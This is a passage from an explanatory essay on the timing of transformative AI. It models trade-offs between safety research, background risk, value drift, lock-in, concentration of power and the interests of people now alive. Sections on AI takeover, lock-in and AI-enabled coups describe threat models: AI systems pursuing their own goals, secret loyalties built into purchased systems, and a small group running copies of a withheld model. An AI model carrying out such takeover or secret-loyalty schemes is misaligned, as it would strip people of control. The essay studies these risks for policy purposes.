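That reply depends on AI being good at the relevant work. Moorhouse notes in the same thread that developers can train a skill more easily when it has plenty of uncontroversial right answers, and people often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like. If AI learned to write software long before it could reason well about ethics, waiting for more capable systems might bring more power but little more wisdom.

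The past few centuries offer some hope that values improve even without a plan. Legal slavery has ended, women have gained rights, and democracy has spread so far that most dictatorships present themselves as democracies. The World Values Survey finds that as societies industrialise, and later move towards knowledge-based work, their values tend to become more secular and more concerned with self-expression.

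Forethought gives several reasons not to assume this trend will continue. People who grew up with modern values will naturally think that history has moved in the right direction. The trend might also be an accident of who industrialised first or who won the Second World War. Liberal values might have spread because they helped economies that depended on human workers, in which case the economic pressure to adopt them could vanish once AI does the work. And much past progress happened because mistreated people organised and protested, which chickens can't do and digital minds designed never to complain couldn't do either.

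Some changes seem to have been for the worse. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, but by 2025 farms were slaughtering over 70 billion land animals a year. A utilitarian who values every additional happy life might also regret smaller families, since the United States would have over a billion people if American women had always averaged at least four children.

The economist Robin Hanson also worries about falling birth rates, as a symptom of what he calls cultural drift. He argues that many small cultures once competed, and those with harmful customs tended to shrink or disappear. Now a few very large cultures change quickly with little selection between them, so harmful values can spread for a long time before anything corrects them. Hanson is mostly concerned with whether a culture can sustain itself, which even a cruel culture can do, but a culture that can't is unlikely to complete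 a long reflection.

Institutions could decay during the extra time. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill warned that economic and technological growth might stall as populations shrink and new ideas become harder to find. Humanity could then spend a long time with weapons able to destroy it and no means of protecting itself. In the running example, such a stall would raise the background risk or slow safety research. It might also lower the quality of a surviving future if people competed more bitterly for wealth that no longer grew.

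This evidence is not enough to reliably estimate how much each extra year changes the quality of a surviving future, or even whether the change is for better or worse. Deliberate work on moral reasoning, or on the laws that govern digital minds, seems more likely to raise quality than time alone.

### Adding quality to the running example

Suppose that quality starts at 10% and changes by a constant share q of its own level each year. The expected value of launching after t years is then the chance of survival multiplied by 10% × e^(qt). Because background risk lowers the value of waiting at the rate h and better quality raises it at the rate q, the stopping rule is the same as before with h − q in place of h. It is best to launch when the transition risk has fallen to

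p = (h − q)/(h − q + r).

If q is 0.05% a year, half the background risk, this threshold is about 0.47% and the best wait grows from 29 years to about 36. If quality instead falls by 0.1% a year, the threshold is about 1.9% and the best wait shrinks to about 23 years. The table gives the expected value of each launch date as a percentage of the best feasible future.

| Years of waiting | Quality falls 0.1% a year | Quality constant | Quality rises 0.05% a year | Quality rises 0.2% a year |
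|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 |
| 10 | 9.12 | 9.21 | 9.26 | 9.40 |
| 23 | 9.38 | 9.60 | 9.71 | 10.05 |
| 29 | 9.35 | 9.62 | 9.76 | 10.20 |
| 36 | 9.26 | 9.60 | 9.78 | 10.32 |
| 50 | 9.04 | 9.50 | 9.74 | 10.50 |
| 100 | 8.19 | 9.05 | 9.51 | 11.05 |

Slow changes in quality shift the best launch date by several years but hardly change the value of waiting. If quality rises by 0.05% a year, someone who wrongly assumes that it is constant and launches after 29 years loses less than 0.2% of the value. The first decade of waiting is worthwhile unless quality falls by more than about 1.4% a year (from 10% to about 8.7% over the decade), because safety work adds so much to the chance of survival in that time.

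In the last column, however, quality improves faster than the background risk accumulates, so waiting raises the expected value for as long as the improvement lasts. If quality rose by 0.2% a year without limit, it would reach 100% after about 1,150 years. Humanity would have only a 32% chance of lasting that long, so someone who counts survival as full success would consider the wait a disaster. But when quality counts too, the expected value would be more than three times that of launching after 29 years.

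This result doesn't justify planning for a thousand-year wait, since no known trend in values has been steady for anything like that long. If the improvement stopped after 60 years, the best choice would be to launch then. The rate, q, must also include only improvement that launching would prevent. If values would improve by 0.2% a year whether or not AI arrived, q is zero and the best wait is again 29 years. If AI advisers would make values improve faster after launch, q is negative and waiting loses some of that improvement.

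### If AI systems directed the future

In the example so far, an AI takeover counts as the loss of everything. The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has argued for versions of the view that a future run by AI systems with their own aims might be about as valuable as one that humans direct. Such systems would have goals and might be conscious, and their civilisation could contain achievement and satisfaction. Humans, on the other hand, might use obedient AI mostly for their own comfort rather than for the good of all.

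The pessimism of *Better Futures* makes this view easier to defend. If human-directed futures achieve only 10% of what is possible, AI-directed ones need only reach 10% to match them. Forethought also finds it less plausible than many people do that, after reflection, humans would agree with each other but not with AIs. If something about morality leads very different people to the same answer, it might lead AIs to it too, but if nothing does, other humans may also end up with values we would reject.

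If an AI-directed future is worth a share x of a human-directed one, and all of the transition risk comes from AI takeover, then each takeover loses only 1 − x of the value and the effective risk today is 20% × (1 − x). If x is 50%, the best wait falls from 29 years to about 22. At 90% it falls to about 7 years, and above about 95% it is best to launch at once. At least with these numbers, Barnett's view removes the case for waiting only if it is almost entirely right.

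A takeover might also leave nothing that matters. If the AI systems had no experiences, their civilisation would be worthless on any view that values only conscious life. Or one system might pursue a single trivial goal, with no other groups left to bargain with. If half of all takeovers ended in one of these ways and the other half produced futures as good as ours, the average future after a takeover would be worth 50% as much as ours, and the best wait would again be about 22 years.

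Some people would reject the comparison even if the AIs were happy. In a comment on MacAskill's post, JackM recalled Tyler Cowen saying that he knew of no utilitarian who would side with happier aliens against humanity, and the philosopher Peter Singer replying that he would. Mathers found this chilling and compared it to justifying the dispossession of Native Americans because newcomers could use the land to support more people. His objection is about what anyone may do to people who already exist, so a calculation of future welfare doesn't answer it.

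Others welcome non-human successors but want to choose them. Moorhouse mentions Dan Faggella's idea of a "worthy successor", in which a great future would differ radically from humanity today, perhaps in its inhabitants as well as its values. Even on that view, an AI that escaped its developers' control would be worthy only by luck. If people wait, they can study whether AI systems are conscious and what those systems value, and can still hand over control later. If people lose control first, they probably can't get it back.

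## Ask who would hold power at each date and what would become permanent

When transformative AI arrives affects who controls the first systems, which matters if whoever controls them can make choices that last. Over ten years, companies can collapse, voters can replace governments, and a country that was behind in AI may take the lead. By comparison, a ten-year delay would put only about 2 parts in a billion of the reachable galaxies out of reach.

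This argument works only if the arrival date affects who gains control and early control has lasting effects. The second condition is harder to believe, because no government in history has lasted even 10,000 years, which is 1% of a million.

### How AI could make a choice permanent

*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals without losing any information, and to build institutions that competently pursue those goals for millions and perhaps trillions of years. The paper defines lock-in as a sharp drop in uncertainty about how something will turn out in the long run. The world can keep changing afterwards, but most of the long-run outcomes that were once possible no longer are.

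MacAskill retells the mechanism in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A country, alliance or company that dominates the world and wants its constitution to last could train an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. It could put the AGI in charge, or build all its military and police robots to obey the constitution, look for anyone making disloyal machines, and accept the AGI's ruling in a dispute. It would store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in many places. Because the working AGIs may drift as they learn, the regime would reload the original from time to time to check them. MacAskill compares these checks to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask what they meant.

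Copying makes accidental loss very unlikely. Suppose the regime keeps ten copies in different places, each with a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and replaces whatever it loses at the end of the year. The chance of losing all ten in a given year is 1 in 10^20, and the chance of this happening at some point in a million years is about 1 in 100 trillion. This assumes the losses are independent, but a war or a saboteur could destroy many copies at once.

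Death has also limited how long anyone could hold power. MacAskill asks what would have happened if Stalin could have uploaded his mind, or trained an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Without outside interference, that regime might never have ended.

The same methods could make an arrangement that keeps power widely shared last as long as a dictatorship. Two countries that could inspect each other's AI systems might build their armies to obey a treaty as well as their own laws, and neither could then break the treaty.

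### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on developers being able to give an AI exactly the goal they choose. Much of safety research is aimed at making that possible, so in the running example the work that reduces the transition risk also makes lock-in easier for the winner. If developers never gain this ability, the greater danger is that AI systems lock in goals of their own.

The AI must also be good enough to replace the soldiers, police and officials a ruler needs, since people can refuse orders. Rivals must be unable to interfere, because one side has won, because attack has become much harder than defence, or because a treaty binds everyone. Finally, someone with the power to lock in their values must want to do so.

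MacAskill thinks the wish is likely, because power helps people promote almost anything they value. Even a liberal government might think it reckless to leave open the possibility of a fascist successor. His historical examples show that people have often had this wish and often failed to fulfil it. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. Mary's settlement ended because she died and the next ruler disagreed with her. An immortal ruler, or one who could design a successor, would not have had that problem.

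### Other ways early choices could last

Lock-in can happen without a single world ruler. Most future minds will probably be AI systems, and their makers will choose their goals. If each generation builds the next to share its moral views, no new generation will challenge them. MacAskill points out that a dictator in such a world might not need surveillance, because the regime could design its citizens to like it.

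People might also change their own beliefs and motives. A believer could make their faith immune to evidence, or a party loyalist could make themselves unable to consider disloyalty. Such changes would tend to last, because someone who wants to obey a teacher, and wants to keep wanting it, has no motive to undo the change. This matters in the long run if the people who change themselves this way also hold power for a very long time.

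Space settlement could make the distribution of wealth permanent. If star systems are easy to defend and hard to capture, a first-come, first-served rule could let the groups that are strongest when settlement begins keep nearly all the resources there will ever be. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. If probes could leave as quickly as Armstrong and Sandberg estimate, this division could happen soon after transformative AI arrives, while the groups in power at its arrival were still in power.

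### Why lock-in might fail

History gives good reason to doubt that any regime or set of values would become permanent. Competition has broken up empires, new generations have drifted from their parents' beliefs, and oppressed people have revolted. Some longtermists therefore expect the effects of present choices to "wash out", apart from the effects of preventing extinction.

MacAskill replies that past change had causes, and if those causes stop, change may stop too. Competition would end if one power won, and would weaken greatly if every power could hold what it has. Checking against a fixed original limits drift. A revolt needs people who want to rebel and security forces who might join them, and a regime could design a society that has neither. New inventions have often upset old regimes too, but a civilisation may eventually run out of major things to invent.

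This answers the objection only if everything works together for an extremely long time. Even a perfectly preserved AGI would have to apply its constitution to situations its writers did not foresee, and whoever briefs the reloaded original on those situations could influence its ruling. A small group of rulers might quarrel. And if other civilisations are as close as Hanson and colleagues estimate, competition could return within 200 million to 2 billion years.

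The best answer to the problem of duration is what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". A government that is secure for 10 years can use that time to become secure for the next 20, then use those 20 to become secure for the next 40. At a constant 1% yearly chance of losing power, a regime has practically no chance of lasting even a few thousand years. But if its periods of security keep doubling in length, and it has a 10% chance of losing power in each period, it would have about a 17% chance of lasting 17 periods, or 1.3 million years. If the chance of losing power also halved with each period, from 10% to 5% and so on, the regime would have about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely.

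We don't know whether any regime could follow such a path, but it shows that a ruler doesn't need a million-year plan at the start. The point of no return could come well before the means of permanent control exist.

MacAskill also argues that extinction is less special than the "wash out" objection assumes. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would build a civilisation while Earth was still habitable. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Preventing human extinction would then mostly affect which civilisation exists here. AI takeover is a clearer case, because the AIs would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who thinks takeover would be bad in the long run is judging that one civilisation would be predictably worse than another, even millions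 of years from now.

That is a strong reply to people who worry about AI takeover but dismiss politics. It is weaker against someone who thinks the effects of both are unpredictable. Human and AI civilisations may also differ more than any two human ones, which would make their long-run value easier to compare. In MacAskill's judgement, events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly through things other than extinction or AI takeover.

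### How a small group could take control

A coup has always needed cooperation from soldiers, officials and at least part of the public, who could refuse. *AI-enabled coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove that protection. A president or general could replace people with AI systems personally loyal to that leader. A developer could build a secret loyalty into a system that the army or civil service later bought. A few people inside a leading company could keep its most capable model to themselves and set huge numbers of copies to work on strategy, hacking and weapons.

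Power could also concentrate without a coup. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn note in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2020) that wages have always been more evenly spread than income from capital. If AI does most of the work, more income goes to whoever owns the AI. Automated policing would also let a regime survive without the support of the wider elite, so the regime's members could keep more for themselves. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Carvalho explores an extreme version, in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He treats this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

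Bostrom and colleagues distinguish concentration of power from reshuffling, in which future rank has little to do with present rank. A delay that let one American company overtake another would reshuffle power without concentrating it. That would matter a great deal to the present leaders, but it would make little difference to the long-run future unless the two companies differed in their willingness to share control.

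In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, one reader argues that attempting such a coup would make an AI takeover much easier. The plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and could not easily use other people to keep those systems in check. If the AI handed over power as promised, that would be good evidence that it was well aligned, but the plotters would find out only after taking the risk. If the reader is right, concentrating power also raises the transition risk, though the running example treats the two as separate.

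Several safeguards could make a coup harder. Auditors could search AI systems for hidden loyalties, the law could restrict who may give orders to military AI, and companies could give several independent bodies access to their strongest models. These safeguards would take time to set up. Bostrom and colleagues point out that international norms and institutions usually take years or decades to design and implement. If transformative AI arrived in 2028, there might be time for company rules and a few emergency laws, but probably not for a tested treaty.

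### Who leads now

When transformative AI arrives affects who holds power only if the leader could be overtaken before then. The leads in 2026 look short. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one index of AI capability. On that index, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Epoch AI also finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

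Other measures put China closer. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7% between the two countries' top models, from Stanford's AI Index. But a gap of a few points on a test can amount to several months of work, especially if both models are near the top of the scale. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 doubts that the Chinese model Kimi K3 has caught up, even though its published scores appear level with the American frontier.

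The lead between companies may be shorter still. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came out six weeks after Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 30 days after Anthropic's Fable 5. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reports that both countries have several organisations near the frontier.

China's position looks weaker in computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. More computing power lets a company run more experiments and, once AI can do research, use more AIs as researchers. A spending gap might therefore matter more later than now.

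A short lead may grow, and MacAskill expects even a small one to become decisive once AI can improve AI. If AI made the leader's research ten times faster while a rival seven months behind continued at today's speed, the leader would make almost six years' worth of today's progress in those seven months. But the rival would probably speed up too, and might steal the leader's models or train its own on the answers those models give. All these comparisons also depend on models that companies have disclosed, so a company that kept its best system for its own use could have a longer lead than public tests suggest.

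### What an early or a late date changes

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, one of today's leading American AI developers almost certainly reaches this point first. Governments have barely begun to use AI, and no binding international agreement on transformative AI exists. Progress afterwards is likely to be very fast, because AI can improve software much sooner than it can build new chip factories. One company or government could therefore pull far ahead before anyone else could respond.

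By 2035, officials and the public will have had years to get used to AI, and perhaps to use it for better decisions and defences. But AI-written propaganda will also have been spreading for years, and China may be making its own advanced chips. Forethought thinks the two countries are about equally likely to lead by 2045. A later transition would also depend more on producing chips and other hardware at scale, which might favour China's industry.

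Two researchers at Forethought, Mia and Will, guessed how likely it is in each world that fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources within about a century, assuming AI systems don't take over. Mia started from the chance that each country gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate everyone else. The last column multiplies out her figures.

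| AI research fully automated by end of | US gains decisive advantage | Extreme concentration if it does | China gains decisive advantage | Extreme concentration if it does | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 85% | 22% | 10% | 50% | 23.7% |
| 2035 | 55% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 20.5% |
| 2045 | 35% | 7% | 50% | 50% | 27.5% |

Mia settled on 24%, 20% and 25%, and Will on 20%, 13.5% and 20%. The totals vary little, but the source of the danger changes almost completely. A seizure of power in the United States accounts for nearly four fifths of Mia's total in 2027, while a Chinese victory accounts for over nine tenths of it in 2045.

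The case against a late date therefore depends mostly on the 50% guess for China. If extreme concentration were only 15% likely after a Chinese victory, the totals would be about 20%, 10% and 10%, and waiting beyond 2035 would no longer increase the danger. The 50% is based only on a view of how China's present political system would behave with a technology nobody has built yet. The falling American figures are also uncertain, because they assume that a later transition would be slower and that institutions would be better prepared.

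Forethought then allows for other catastrophes, for whether enough of the people in power have good values, and for whether those people reflect and bargain well. Mia's estimates make a surviving future worth about 29% more if the date is 2035 instead of 2027, and Will's make it worth about 54% more. Both rank 2045 below 2035. But they differ widely on some inputs. Assuming society has avoided the earlier dangers, Mia puts the chance that power goes to enough people with good values at 57% for 2027, and Will puts it at 16%. They call many of their numbers "illegible guesses" and say they could have ranked the shortest timeline first if they had made them on a different day.

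Using these estimates to judge a delay has another problem. Forethought expects a slower transition in 2045 partly because, if AI is hard to improve, it will arrive late and improve slowly afterwards. Deliberately delaying AI does not make it harder to improve, and if chips kept accumulating during the delay, progress could even be faster when it resumed. A world where AI happens to arrive in 2035 may therefore be safer than one where people held it back until 2035, unless they used the extra years to build the advantages the first world had.

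The effect of a slowdown also depends on who slows down. If every American developer stopped for a year while Chinese developers kept their present pace, the pause would be longer than the average American lead of seven months. Agreements between governments and companies to slow down together would have a different effect.

Democracy might also be weaker if transformative AI arrives later. MacAskill lists India, Hungary and Turkey among the countries where leaders have recently entrenched or extended their power. If that became the general trend, courts and parliaments would be weaker in 2045 than in 2028. Nobody knows whether it will, and the extra years would also give voters time to reverse it. The leading countries' institutions matter most, so a worldwide average would be weak evidence either way.

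Uncertainty about who will win could make an early agreement easier. Bostrom and colleagues note that nobody knows who will build superintelligent AI, or where. Most people would rather be sure of control over their own life than have a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten lives, so a promise to share power and wealth works like insurance. A company that is clearly about to win has much less reason to make that promise. Extra time to negotiate is therefore more useful while the race is still open, and governments lose much of the benefit if they wait until the leader is obvious.

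### Control in the running example

Suppose that a surviving future has a quality of 0.5 if control is broadly shared and 0.1 if a small group holds it. Like the other numbers in the example, these are illustrative. If shared control has a 60% chance, the expected quality is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34.

If a different date lowers that chance to 50%, the expected quality is

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30.

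The fall is about 12%, which is about 60 million times the loss from galaxies receding for ten years. A change of less than 1 in 500 million in the chance of shared control would therefore matter as much as that loss. But the calculation doesn't show whether an earlier or a later date would improve that chance.

The gains in safety are closer in size to the effects on control. Waiting ten years raises the chance of survival from 80% to about 92%. The table combines this gain with different effects on control and compares the results with launching today with a 60% chance of shared control.

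| Chance of shared control after ten years | Expected quality | Survival multiplied by quality | Compared with launching today (0.272) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.26 | 0.239 | 12% worse |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.276 | 2% better |
| 60% | 0.34 | 0.313 | 15% better |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.350 | 29% better |

A fall of about 11 percentage points in the chance of shared control would cancel the benefit of ten years of safety progress. Someone who expects a delay to hand AI to a dictatorship could therefore oppose it while accepting that it would save many lives. If they instead expect the delay to produce good laws, they have nearly twice as much to gain from it as they would calculate from survival alone.

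A small group might use its power well. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that growth could be so great that 5% of world output would give everyone a $40,000 income and excellent healthcare, so even a fairly selfish ruler could afford to be generous. But MacAskill thinks people who seize power are more likely than average to be cruel or manipulative, and a ruler nobody can contradict has little reason to question their own values. If the quality under concentrated control were 0.4 instead of 0.1, the loss from the ten-point fall in shared control would be only about 2%.

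There is also an argument for some concentration of power. Bostrom and colleagues consider a future in which anyone can cheaply build a weapon that destroys humanity, and only an actor with overwhelming power can prevent this. In the example, a single ruler who guaranteed survival would produce a value of 0.1, compared with 0.4 for shared control with a 20% risk of catastrophe. The ruler would do as well as shared control only if the future under the ruler had a quality of at least 0.4, or if the risk under shared control were at least 80%.

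Finally, the 12% assumes that the first arrangement of power lasts. If there is only a 10% chance of that, and otherwise later events bring the expected quality back to 0.34 whoever started in charge, the expected loss is about 1.2%. At a 1% chance, it is about 0.12%, which is more than half a million times the loss from receding galaxies but far smaller than the 15% gained from safety. Scepticism about lock-in is therefore a good reason to put survival ahead of who holds power when choosing a date, but only almost total scepticism would make the receding galaxies matter more than who holds power.

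## Count what delay costs people now alive

On the impersonal view, a safer launch is worth far more than an earlier one. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* that a person-affecting utilitarian instead has to balance speed against safety, because people now alive might die either in a catastrophe or of old age before the benefits arrive.

How much speed matters then depends on whether anyone alive today could live to enjoy those benefits. If nobody could, Bostrom reasoned, each of us would lose about 40 years of life in a sudden extinction, which would be a disaster, but one comparable to world poverty or disease. But he thought it overconfident to put the chance of a breakthrough against ageing in our lifetimes below 1%. Even a small chance of an enormously long and good life could outweigh those 40 years.

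### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Critics of AI companies often compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. In his 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom objects that someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, while about 170,000 people already die every day without superintelligence. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who can have a risky operation now, wait for a better surgeon, or refuse surgery and probably die.

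Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. This is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). He also assumes that, with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. He considers this cautious, because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents, infections and suicides that kill young people.

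Suppose the only choice is between launching now, with a chance x that everyone dies at once, and never launching. Launching gives people more expected years if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%. If those lives were also twice as good as lives today, it would be 67%.

The 97% threshold shows only that, on these assumptions, a launch at any lower risk would raise life expectancy. It doesn't justify launching at almost any risk, because the comparison leaves out the option of launching later. If the risk were 97% and fell by a tenth each year, people now alive would do best to wait nearly 16 years. Bostrom himself told a reader that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" could be highly misleading.

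### The best date for people now alive

His next model lets people choose when to launch. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). As before, the transition risk starts at p₀ and falls at the continuous rate r. Someone alive today can then expect to live

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years if the launch comes after t years. The first part counts the years before launch. The second multiplies the chance of living to see the launch by the chance that it goes well, and then by 1,400 years.

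A little more waiting removes transition risk at the rate r × p, where p is the risk at that moment. It also gives people some ordinary life in the meantime, worth m₁ for each year when measured against a prize of 1,400 years. Against this, people die at the rate m₀, and those deaths forfeit the prize in the share of cases, 1 − p, in which the launch would have gone well. Waiting therefore pays as long as r × p + m₁ is greater than m₀ × (1 − p). The two sides are equal when

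p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

In the running example this threshold is 18.6%. The transition risk starts at 20%, so it reaches the threshold after about eight months, compared with 29 years on the impersonal view. If the risk started at 50%, it would take a little over nine years. Both calculations treat safety research the same way, but the impersonal one weighs it against a 0.1% yearly chance of losing humanity, and the person-affecting one weighs it against a 2.5% yearly chance that each person dies.

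| Wait | Expected remaining life of someone now alive | Humanity's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,120 years | 80.0% |
| 8 months | 1,121 years | 81.3% |
| 3 years | 1,112 years | 85.2% |
| 10 years | 1,023 years | 92.1% |
| 20 years | 844 years | 95.6% |
| 29 years | 692 years | 96.2% |

The exact figure of eight months matters little, because waiting that long instead of launching at once adds less than one year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Waiting three years reduces life expectancy by less than 1%, but waiting 29 years reduces it by nearly 40%.

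A bigger problem is that the model assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths next year among the world's eight billion people. The actual figure, at 170,000 deaths a day, is about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. People now alive do have about 40 years left on average, but most of them will die decades from now, when they are old. Assuming a constant rate moves many of those deaths into the next few years and so exaggerates the harm of a short delay.

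The stopping rule still works if m₀ is the death rate at the time of launch among people alive today. That rate will rise from 0.8% as this group ages. If it is 1% when the decision comes, the threshold falls to about 8% and the best wait in the running example is eight or nine years, which is still much shorter than 29 years but much longer than eight months.

### What moves the date

Bostrom keeps the 2.5% death rate when he adds time preference, quality of life and risk aversion to the model, so these results are more useful for showing whether each consideration favors earlier or later dates than for the dates themselves.

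In the basic model, pure time preference favours waiting. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 years today, while a life without superintelligence is worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the ordinary one, compared with 35 times without discounting, so people have more reason to protect the life they already have. In the running example, the wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years. The highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now beats never launching falls from 97% to 44%.

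The effect reverses if life after launch is also better, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for the improvement. The table gives the best wait when the transition risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. The figures are from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, except 9.2 years, which follows from the paper's formula.

| Pure time preference | Life after launch no better than now | Life after launch twice as good |
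|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 years | 9.2 years |
| 1.5% a year | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% a year | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 5% a year | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

The general formula shows where the change happens. If q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after launch, and ρ is the rate of pure time preference, the threshold is

p = ((m₀ + ρ) − (q₀/q₁)(m₁ + ρ))/(m₀ + ρ + r).

If quality of life stays the same after launch, ρ cancels out of the numerator, so a higher ρ only increases the denominator, which lowers the threshold and lengthens the wait. If life after launch is better, a higher ρ raises the numerator too. With safety progress of 10% a year, a higher ρ starts to shorten the wait once life after launch is about 23% better than life now. Most people who hope for superintelligence expect a much larger improvement than that.

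**Better life after launch** favours an earlier date, up to a point. With a 50% initial risk and a 3% discount rate, the wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7 if life becomes twice as good, and to 4.1 if it becomes ten times as good. Even infinitely good lives would leave a wait of about 3.6 years. Once the improvement is large enough, the chance of getting it matters most, and waiting improves that chance as long as safety progress outpaces death and discounting.

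**Risk aversion** favours waiting. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them, which suggests they value the later years of a long life less than the earlier ones. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics, in which the value of a lifespan is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Someone with this preference would need about a 60% chance of doubling their remaining years to accept the gamble. In the running example, with a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after launch, this changes the advice from launching at once to waiting about a year. The effect is small because the estimated aversion is mild. That estimate comes from research on ordinary lifespans, and someone who cared little about living past 200 would be much more cautious.

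Bostrom argues that **priority for the worst off** favours an earlier date because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Those close to death also can't wait for better odds. On his formula, someone with ten years left should want an immediate launch at any risk below about 48%. By contrast, a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has a death rate about as low as it would be with superintelligence in his model, so if only her lifespan matters, she loses almost nothing by waiting until she starts to age.

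The old are worse off than the young if we count the years they have left, but better off if we count the years they have already lived. Bostrom rejects the idea that having lived longer weakens someone's claim to more life. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to it.

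Bostrom also considers a "full cup" view, on which life beyond about 70 adds little. This would favour launching much later, since the old would gain little from a launch and the young could lose the decades they expect. He replies that long lives may seem unappealing only because old age now brings illness and loneliness. Even so, in a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

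### The missing future generations

Bostrom posted the paper on the forum LessWrong, where its moral starting point drew the most criticism. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, compared it to asking what someone should do if they wanted to avoid death and were indifferent to killing other people. He argued that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. He also complained that the paper often leaves out its moral assumption. For example, it calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without specifying that this is for someone who gives no weight to future generations.

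Bostrom said in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that, all things considered, he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, and that studying one part at a time helps when ethics is complicated. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who may live thousands of years from now. His earlier papers on extinction took the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments behave than the person-affecting view is.

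Habryka answered that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. If a politician learned that everyone on Earth was about to become infertile but would otherwise live happily, they would call it a catastrophe. He pointed out that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. His reply is strong because even a small concern for the future has a large effect on the best date, as the last part of this section shows.

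Other commenters defended the approach. One argued that if we give weight to each of 10^23 or more potential people, the billions now alive count for almost nothing, and that no moral view should have that result. He cited falling birth rates as evidence that most people care mainly about those who already exist, and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the plainest way, did not judge extinction to be uniquely bad. He admitted that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low. Another commenter defended person-affecting views as a sincere form of altruism, arguing that it is not obvious that creating happy people is as good as helping those who suffer now.

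Another commenter worried that rerunning the model each year could produce the same three-year wait every time, so that the launch never came. This would happen only if safety research made no progress between runs. The rule is to launch once risk falls to a set level, so each year of progress shortens the remaining wait. Births do push the launch back slightly, because they keep the population young and its death rate low. People alive in ten years may therefore want to wait a year or two longer than people alive today would choose for themselves.

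### What people want besides more years

The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the model represents even existing people poorly. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. He thought the surgery analogy hid this, because the calculation lets a social planner decide on the operation without asking what the patient wants.

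Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. Concern for children favours a later date, but he noted that people also love their parents and grandparents, which favours an earlier one. The paper suggests the two roughly cancel out. He thought AI could help people understand a world that is already mysterious to most of them. As for the patient, he said the analysis was meant to inform a choice, whoever makes it. He left people's wish that the world not end to a separate study of existential risk, which he had not written. That omission matters most, because the people who hold this wish already exist, so frustrating it is a loss to them even on a person-affecting view.

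The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a related criticism in *Full speed ahead!*. He writes that if you asked ordinary people what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, most would not say 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would think you were crazy for asking. Overriding their answer on the grounds that they misunderstand their own interests would be paternalism, which he rejects when a mistake would kill everyone.

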